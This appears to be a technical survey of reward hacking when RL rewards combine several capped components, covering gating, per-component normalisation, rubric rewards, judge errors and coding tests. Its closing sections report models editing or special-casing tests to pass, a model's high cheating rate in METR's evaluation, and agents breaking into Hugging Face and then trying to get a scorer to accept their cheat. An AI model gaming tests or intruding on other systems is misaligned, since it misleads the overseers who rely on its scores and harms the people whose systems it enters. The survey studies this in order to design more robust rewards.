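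Li and colleagues built a small mathematical model of the failure. It has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. For a given prompt, the policy chooses among three actions:

- The null action earns neither reward.
- The auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability $\eta$ it earns the primary reward too.
- The primary action earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$.

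So $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the primary action gives a correct answer 91% of the time and the auxiliary action only 10% of the time. But an equal sum of the two rewards, divided by two, averages 0.505 for the primary action and 0.55 for the auxiliary one. In general, if $f$ is the rule that combines the rewards, the auxiliary action's lead is

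$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)].$$

Their Theorem 1 shows that GRPO will then move all of the policy's probability to the auxiliary action, even if the primary action starts out much more likely. The theorem assumes that $f$ is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the two scores leaves the result unchanged. Earning a second reward must never lower the result, and earning one must give a higher result than earning none. Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be below 1. The theorem also simplifies training by assuming that each update equals its expected value and that there is no clipping or KL penalty.

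The proof compares the two actions under the same random draw. With probability $\eta$, each action earns both rewards. Otherwise the auxiliary action always earns one reward, while the primary action earns one only with probability $\rho$. So the auxiliary action never earns less and sometimes earns more. Since an output's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, the auxiliary action has a higher expected advantage, whatever the current policy.

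The advantages in a group always add up to zero. While the null action is still common, both of the others can have positive advantages, and the primary action's probability may even rise if the policy chooses it more often than the auxiliary action. The null action loses probability throughout. Once it has almost disappeared, only two actions remain, so the auxiliary action, which has the higher reward, must have a positive advantage and the primary action a negative one. From then on, the auxiliary action replaces the primary one.

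Li and colleagues calculated an example in which a policy starts with probabilities of 50% for the null action, 5% for the auxiliary action and 45% for the primary one. The primary action becomes more likely at first, but after 10,235 updates the auxiliary action has a probability of 99%. If the true objective is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity, the final policy gets a true reward of 0.19, whereas the primary action would have given 0.83.

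The theorem also covers GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so standardisation isn't the underlying cause. A cap wouldn't help either, because both rewards already have a maximum of 1. However, the result depends on the three actions available. None of them represents concise reasoning, which would earn both rewards more often than a guess does. The takeover can also take far more updates than a typical training run, about a million for one choice of $\eta$ and $\rho$.

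Whether the takeover counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If only correctness matters, the takeover is hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the true objective is a weighted sum, with weights $w_P$ for the primary reward and $w_A$ for the auxiliary one, the takeover is hacking only when $\rho\,w_P > w_A$. When serious attempts rarely succeed and brevity is valuable, the short guess may be the better choice.

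### Training results

The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard maths problems for 500 steps without a KL penalty. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was 1 for answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it was 1 for any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in an automatic marker. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. The table shows *pass@4*, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is correct, on problems the models hadn't trained on.

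| Reward used in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
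| Gate | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models ended up giving nine-token answers with a guessed number and no working. The 4B model was right on 20.7% of single attempts and on 22.0% of problems when it had four attempts, so it was repeating almost the same guess each time.

The brevity reward dominated despite its cap of 1 because the short template met the limit nearly every time, while correct reasoning was hard to produce.

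The 4B model's score of 0.220 is still higher than its score before training, when its answers averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512 and many were probably cut off. If correctness is the true objective, this run therefore doesn't count as hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which compares the final policy with a reference policy. However, the run clearly lost most of the improvement that training on correctness alone would have produced.

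The minimum rule failed even though it never rewards a short wrong answer. It also gives nothing for a long correct answer, so it gives no incentive to keep reasoning. Before training, only 0.3% of the 4B model's answers were both correct and short. The policy seems to have learned from occasional short guesses that were correct. In the negative-answer setting, no answer to the other 95% of problems could earn anything, so training probably didn't discourage wrong answers to those problems. The 4B model gave negative answers 76% of the time.

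The Lagrangian rule, which Li and colleagues adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, adds the auxiliary reward with a weight that increases when fewer than half of the answers earn it and decreases when more than half do. Once most answers earned the reward, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. With the brevity reward, the answers still ended up nine tokens long. By then the policy had probably stopped producing worked solutions, so training on correctness could only favor some guesses over others. This suggests that a component can do lasting damage before it saturates, even if it adds nothing to the reward afterwards.

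The 0.9/0.1 sum worked in one of the four settings, the 4B model with the negative-answer reward. It failed for the smaller model, which ended up giving negative answers almost every time at every weight tested, from 0.1 to 0.5. The mathematical model predicts that, under exact policy-gradient training, the policy ends up choosing the primary action if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below $\rho$. Under GRPO, the ratio must be much lower on hard problems. Even a ratio of one in a thousand is too high when $\rho$ is 0.3, $\eta$ is zero and the policy starts by mostly choosing the auxiliary action. So no single weight is likely to suit a mixture of easy and hard problems.

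A KL penalty didn't solve the problem at either strength tested. With a coefficient of 0.01, the equal sum still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1, the models barely improved on their starting accuracy.

Tests on other models and tasks gave mostly similar results. With the negative-answer reward, the equal sum reduced pass@4 from 0.926 to 0.075 on an 8B Llama model. A 30B Qwen3 model kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run before its accuracy collapsed to 0.044. On programming problems, a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds reduced the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350. When the reward required finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, pass@4 fell to 0.108.

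### Gating on a trusted component

Li and colleagues call their remedy *Trust-Anchored Gating* (TAG). One component acts as the *anchor*, and the others count only if the output satisfies it. For anchor $R_P$ and a single auxiliary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much the auxiliary reward adds. The gate column in the earlier table uses $\lambda = 1$. A second theorem shows that, in the three-action model, GRPO then moves all probability to the primary action from any starting point, provided that $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below 1. An output that earns only the auxiliary reward gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive.

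In the maths experiments, the gate shortened the answers and kept most of the accuracy. The 4B model's answers averaged 175 tokens, compared with 310 under correctness-only training, while pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. On programming problems, the gated 4B model matched correctness-only training, and its programs ran somewhat faster. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 had little effect on the smaller model's accuracy.

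But with the gate, many wrong answers were short too. By the end of training, 38.6% of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong, while 16.4% were short and correct. When the model was trained only for correctness, 11.4% of all its answers were short. The gate gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the model seems to have learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then done the same on problems it couldn't.

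If the designer doesn't already know which component should be the anchor, TAG trains the starting model on each component separately for 300 steps and selects the one that changes the model least. The idea is that a cheat is usually something the starting model almost never does, so learning it requires a large change. Li and colleagues measure the change as KL divergence per token on text from the trained model, because text from the starting model would hardly ever contain the cheat. In every maths and programming setting where they ran this test, the auxiliary component changed the model at least 2.8 times as much as correctness did, so the method always selected correctness.

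Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove that a component is trustworthy. A reward for correct punctuation would hardly change a model that already punctuates well, so the method might choose it over a reward for solving problems. They also note that TAG assumes exactly one component should have priority, that the separate training runs require extra computation, and that the proofs cover only two pass/fail rewards. The auxiliary rewards in the experiments were artificial, which made the cheating easy to measure but makes the results weaker evidence about rewards that designers have chosen with care.

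### Normalising each component separately

Another approach keeps all the components on an equal footing but standardises each one before adding them together. *MO-GRPO* calculates the advantage of output $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is its score on component $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the other outputs in the group as well. GDPO does the same and then standardises the results across the whole training batch, so that updates don't grow as designers add components.

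The two methods address different problems. GDPO is meant to preserve information that GRPO loses. For example, a group might have two answers, each scored on two pass/fail components. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO gives the same advantages for 0 and 1, because the answers differ on only one component. For 0 and 2 they differ on both, so GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch step. With GDPO, the answer that satisfies both components gets a larger update.

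Normalising rewards separately doesn't determine which one should matter more. Suppose a policy is rewarded for correctness and brevity, and it produces two answers that are correct and long and a third that is wrong and short. With equal weights, the standardised scores cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero. GDPO therefore provides no signal here, although Liu and colleagues give a case like this as one where it provides a signal that GRPO misses. If the designer halves the weight of brevity after normalisation, the correct answers each get an advantage of +0.29 and the wrong one gets −0.58.

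MO-GRPO normalises each reward component separately to handle components with different amounts of variation. Suppose two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5. In very large groups, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second component almost completely determines the update. With separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71. However, multiplying all of a component's scores by the same positive number then has no effect. Reducing a pass/fail bonus from 1 to 0.1 no longer limits its influence, so the designer has to apply the weight after normalisation instead.

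Researchers trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model sometimes raised its readability score by writing in English instead of Japanese. Another language model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model in 35.6% of comparisons. With MO-GRPO, that share rose to 68.8%.

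A similar problem occurred in Chinese, where 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. When the researchers repaired the readability score by adding a large penalty for the wrong language, GRPO's rate fell to 1.2%, and its win rate against the untrained model was 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Much of the original problem therefore came from how easy the readability score was to exploit.

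Balancing the components doesn't help when one of them is easier to earn. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the 4B model trained with MO-GRPO had a pass@4 of 0.217 under the brevity reward and 0.021 under the negative-answer reward, about the same as with the equal sum. According to the paper that introduced MO-GRPO, equal weighting is also unsuitable when one objective should have priority, as safety might over style. Li and colleagues didn't test GDPO, but its extra batch step rescales the whole update without changing the balance between components.

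Liu and colleagues found that GDPO works better with a gate. They trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition maths with rewards for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and the effect was clear only at 0.25. They then added the gate, which gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

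| Training | Accuracy (%) | Responses over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ungated length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, ungated length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

The gate allowed more long responses, as one would expect once a long correct answer earned more than a short wrong one. The benefit was less consistent on the other four test sets. With GRPO, adding the gate lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on three of them and left the fourth unchanged.

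### Gates in systems that use tools

The experiments so far used two or three reward components, but practical systems often have more. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent, a language model that looks up information over several turns before answering. Its reward had five components, and adding them linearly led to reward hacking and a collapse in training. Verma fixed this by gating the reward on correctness.

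Verma names the gate after SiLU, a function that multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. SiLU stays near zero for low inputs and rises smoothly, so a gate with this shape can open gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. Training on answer accuracy alone, without the other components, collapsed in a case where training on the multi-component reward did not. Without rewards for behaviour, the agent also made too many tool calls. GDPO failed for Verma too. These results come from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, and Verma describes some of the comparisons needed to isolate each change as unfinished. They suggest that the problem occurs outside artificial tests, but they are weak evidence about how well gating works in general.

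A gate can also depend on the type of task instead of the policy's success. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained a voice agent that reasons while the user is still speaking. A preference for brevity on every task gradually damaged its ability to chain tool calls, using the result of one search as the input for the next. They then used different rewards for different types of task and trained with reinforcement learning on the agent's own outputs. Task completion rose from 48% to about 73%, and all their measures of correctness improved. Training on preference pairs could improve some of these goals only at the expense of others, so the gain may depend on the training method as well as the reward.

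### When a gate fails

A gated reward can't train the policy until the policy sometimes satisfies the component that opens the gate. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, fewer than 1% do. When the gate depends on a pass/fail correctness reward, the groups without a success produce no update. An ungated sum would still train the policy on those groups, for example to use the right format, although it might also reinforce the wrong behavior.

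A gate can bring little benefit on hard problems. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model that initially solved about 6% of its maths problems. Training on correctness alone raised its accuracy to 20.1%. With a brevity reward added, accuracy reached 17.9% under the gate and 17.2% under the ungated sum, where answers had collapsed to about eight tokens. A designer could train on easier problems first, or give partial credit within the correctness component, but partial credit brings back the risks of tiers. If passing half the tests is enough to open the gate, a program that passes half of them and runs quickly may earn more than one that passes most of them but runs slowly.

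A program can fake the component that opens the gate. Suppose a program that hard-codes the expected outputs always passes its tests and always runs fast. Under correctness-only training, it earns 1, while an honest program that passes 60% of the time averages 0.6. Now add a speed reward behind the gate with $\lambda = 1$, and suppose half of the honest programs that pass are also fast. The hard-coded program still earns 1, but the honest one now averages 0.45. The gated speed reward increases the hard-coded program's lead from 0.4 to 0.55, because faking correctness unlocks that reward too.

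Choosing the anchor that changes the model least gives limited protection against this. Li and colleagues assume that at least one component has no shortcut that the starting model would rarely use. If every component has such a shortcut, the method still selects an anchor, favouring the component whose shortcut looks most like the model's ordinary behaviour.

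## Checklists and pass/fail tests as capped rewards

No program can check whether medical advice or an essay is good, so designers often train on a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model marks as met or unmet. Each criterion is a threshold reward, so meeting it more thoroughly earns nothing extra. Likewise, a program can't do better on a test suite than pass every test. Both rewards therefore have a built-in cap. A policy can exploit them by meeting the listed items while qualities outside the list get worse, or by reaching the maximum through a method nobody intended.

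Researchers who study these rewards have mostly varied the judge, the way of combining criteria, or the test conditions. They haven't compared capped and uncapped versions of the same reward. Their results show that models can hack a capped reward, but not that the cap caused the hacking.

### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum. In the form given by *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a rubric with $m$ criteria pays

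$$R = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $i$ describes the answer and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is negative for things the answer should avoid. An answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one earns exactly 1, so the clip never lowers a score. It only raises negative scores to 0, so an answer whose penalties already outweigh its points loses nothing by adding more faults.

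Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 2 points for explaining when to seek urgent care and 1 point each for five easier items: taking the baby's temperature, offering fluids, letting the baby rest, adding a medical disclaimer and using clear headings. An answer that covers urgent care, temperature and fluids earns 4 of the 7 points, or 0.57. An answer that omits urgent care but includes all five easier items earns 5 points, or 0.71. Raising the weight on urgent care above 3 would reverse the ranking, but adding a few more easy items would restore the original order.

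*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar incentive in a real medical rubric before any training. It measured how the reward changed when an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect, because no criterion prohibited it.

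### When the judge makes mistakes

A rubric reward can fail because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric itself is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric.

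For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but was not used in training. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

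If the training judge and the panel apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree, the difference comes from the judges. To track these disagreements, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit in the previous 25 training steps, weighted by points, were rejected by all three panel members.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned points given for things that no panel member accepted rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A better judge therefore greatly reduced this kind of hacking but didn't eliminate it.

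HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The run with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The run with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for about a third of the 53,447 cases. They passed answers that met only some parts of a criterion, inferred statements that the answer never made, or accepted content that was only loosely related. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions. Pass/fail marking probably contributes, because a judge has to round a half-met criterion up or down, and training reinforces the kinds of answers that the judge rounds up.

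Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled its answers, and calculated how probable those answers were when the policy didn't have the rubric. This probability should rise as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In training with the weaker judge, it peaked partway through, within 100 steps of the highest score from the three frontier models, while the weaker judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A designer could use the peak to decide when to stop training.

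### Qualities that the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the same three panel models compare answers with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The judges and the models they compared were the same, so the reversal must come from the rubric's criteria.

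The panel also rated several qualities on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points during training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. The pattern resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimising an incomplete proxy depletes the qualities the proxy omits.

One likely reason is that listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more factual claims,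 including more false ones.

By this count, the trained policy still missed more than half of the presence criteria, so the total reward was probably well below its maximum. If capping had an effect, it came from the caps on individual criteria. Once an answer mentions a drug interaction, explaining it accurately may add no reward, while mentioning another item adds more. That would be displacement, but an uncapped rubric that rewarded every extra mention might have produced even longer answers.

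Mahmoud and colleagues describe their explanation as correlational. They ran each configuration only once, and the language models on their panel could miss the same problems as the training judges. A more direct test would be to give more weight to criteria about errors and check whether the decline shrinks.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

Another explanation, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is that adding up separate criteria causes much of the damage. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on medical questions with an ordinary weighted sum as the reward. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and *appropriateness*, the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria kept out of training. The second set includes, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

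Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. The reward is

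$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's total weight. Each group works like a small gate. In the fever example, suppose urgent care, temperature and fluids form one group worth 4 points, and the other three items form another worth 3. The answer that covers urgent care still earns 0.57, while the one that omits it drops from 0.71 to 0.43.

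Grouping also changes how much reward each improvement adds. Suppose the policy independently explains urgent care in 20% of its answers, mentions temperature in 90%, and mentions fluids in 90%. Under the weighted sum, raising the urgent care rate by one percentage point adds twice as much reward as raising the fluids rate by the same amount. Under grouping, it adds 4.5 times as much, because urgent care is usually the only missing item in its group.

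ProRubric also gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. The table compares ProRubric with other rewards for the same medical questions. All results for trained models are averages of three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
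| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Halving the length limit, which made answers 42% shorter, recovered only 1.1 points, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions and examples didn't cause the loss either.

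However, the table gives little support to the idea that every criterion must hold. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did just as well as ProRubric. So did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group, with an appropriateness of 36.3. None of the successful methods awards points for each criterion separately.

None of these reinforcement-learning rewards brought appropriateness back to its starting level. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so adding material can still raise the reward, and its answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to about 9,800 after. Two judges without a rubric disagreed about whether its medical answers were better than the untrained model's.

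The benefit also depends on the subject. In science, grouping with the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, versus 7.5 for the full method. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even under the ordinary sum. ProRubric had the best average over seven benchmarks (46.9, versus 45.6 for the weighted sum) but did slightly worse on ResearchQA, where broad coverage is part of the goal.

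A model has to create the groups once for each prompt, and the researchers didn't measure how much the new rubrics changed the resources needed for judging. Larger groups also make learning harder. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every answer earned the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, so GRPO learned nothing from those sets.

This explanation is compatible with the incomplete rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. The training criteria were incomplete in that they didn't penalise burying a referral under other advice. Because the scores for each criterion were added up, giving more advice was the easiest way to gain points.

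### Dropping some of the criteria

A fixed rubric lets a policy benefit from the same trick at every training step. If many rubrics ask for a "well-organized" answer, a standard bulleted summary can earn that point everywhere. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They keep at least three criteria and use the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so that those answers are compared fairly.

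One answer might lead its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only about 6% of the time. Broad improvements therefore receive a steadier signal than tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

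They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, to check the answers on other benchmarks. Without dropout, Sonnet's medical score for the 8B model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The next table shows Sonnet's scores for this model.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
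|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline and barely raised the best score. In the science runs with half the criteria dropped, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout needs no extra judge calls and hardly changed the reward on the training task. But dropping 60% of the criteria in the medical runs left the score 0.5 points below the run without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

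Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria as a block. This further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

They also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed, much as SAW does for reward components. This lowered the late medical score from 28.2% in the unmodified run to 27.0%. One possible reason is that the policy's answers also differ on criteria it is learning to game.

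In the medical task, the policy trained without dropout earned about 98% of the maximum reward during steps 400 to 600. Because the total reward was nearly saturated, displacement could explain some of the late decline. But the decline had started well before step 400, and there was no uncapped run for comparison.

### Vetoes and repaired rubrics

Some designers change the rubric when they see how a policy exploits it. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) automates this by comparing the policy's highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If a judge model decides that the policy's answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition. Otherwise, the judge uses the most important difference in quality between the two answers to sharpen the rubric.

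In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the rubric asked only whether the output was a script. The policy returned program code. CARE added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, and enforced it with a veto. If $r(y)$ is the ordinary rubric score for answer $y$, and $s_j(y)$ is 1 when the answer respects prohibition $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y) \prod_j s_j(y).$$

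Under a veto, violating a single prohibition reduces the reward to zero. If one of ten equally weighted criteria is a prohibition, an answer that violates it but meets the other nine scores 0.9 under an ordinary average and zero under the veto.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base on InfoBench, which tests instruction following, and Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of difficult user requests. "Repairs" means the system responded to suspected hacking but didn't add criteria for other differences in quality.

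| Training | InfoBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 2.0 |
| Repairs without a veto | 80.8 | 3.4 |
| Repairs with a veto | 82.9 | 5.3 |
| Repairs without reference answers | 77.4 | 4.4 |
| Full CARE | 83.9 | 10.7 |

The veto added about two points on each benchmark, but it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a good answer respects four prohibitions and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each, the answer loses its whole reward about 19% of the time.

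The reference answers reduce this risk. Decisions about whether an answer was a hack agreed with frontier judges 95.2% of the time with references and 65.3% without them. Repairs made without references also lowered the InfoBench score below that of the fixed rubric. CARE therefore needs a good reference answer for every prompt and an extra comparison at every training step.

Designers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes bad answers that earn full marks and another revises the rubric to catch them. For instance, a rubric for a question about France's capital might give full marks to an answer that says "Paris" but also claims that Paris is in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model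 had written directly. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can only fix weaknesses that the first model finds, whereas CARE can respond to new ones that appear during training.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A test suite avoids the judgment calls that a rubric needs, but a model can pass the tests without completing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this by changing the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. The models were told to follow the instructions but could pass the tests only by violating them, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

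They built these tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects with many files, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of shorter programming problems. When a single expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, it passed 54%. Some models mostly edited the tests, despite instructions not to, while others often wrote code that treated the tests as special cases.

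Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model could ask for help. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On SWE-bench, letting a model give up and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

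Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of that performance but prevented only some kinds of cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models multiple attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

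The benchmark measures what trained models do and isn't used to reward them. During training, if all the sampled programs pass by cheating, every advantage is zero. The cap then removes any incentive to cheat more elaborately, but the reward also provides no signal to move the policy back to honest solutions.

More recent evaluations found similar behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits.

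The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to review and approve the post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

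Another case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI by three investigators. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a post of the same title that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue a test score by unintended means, but it doesn't show how the cap on that score affected them.

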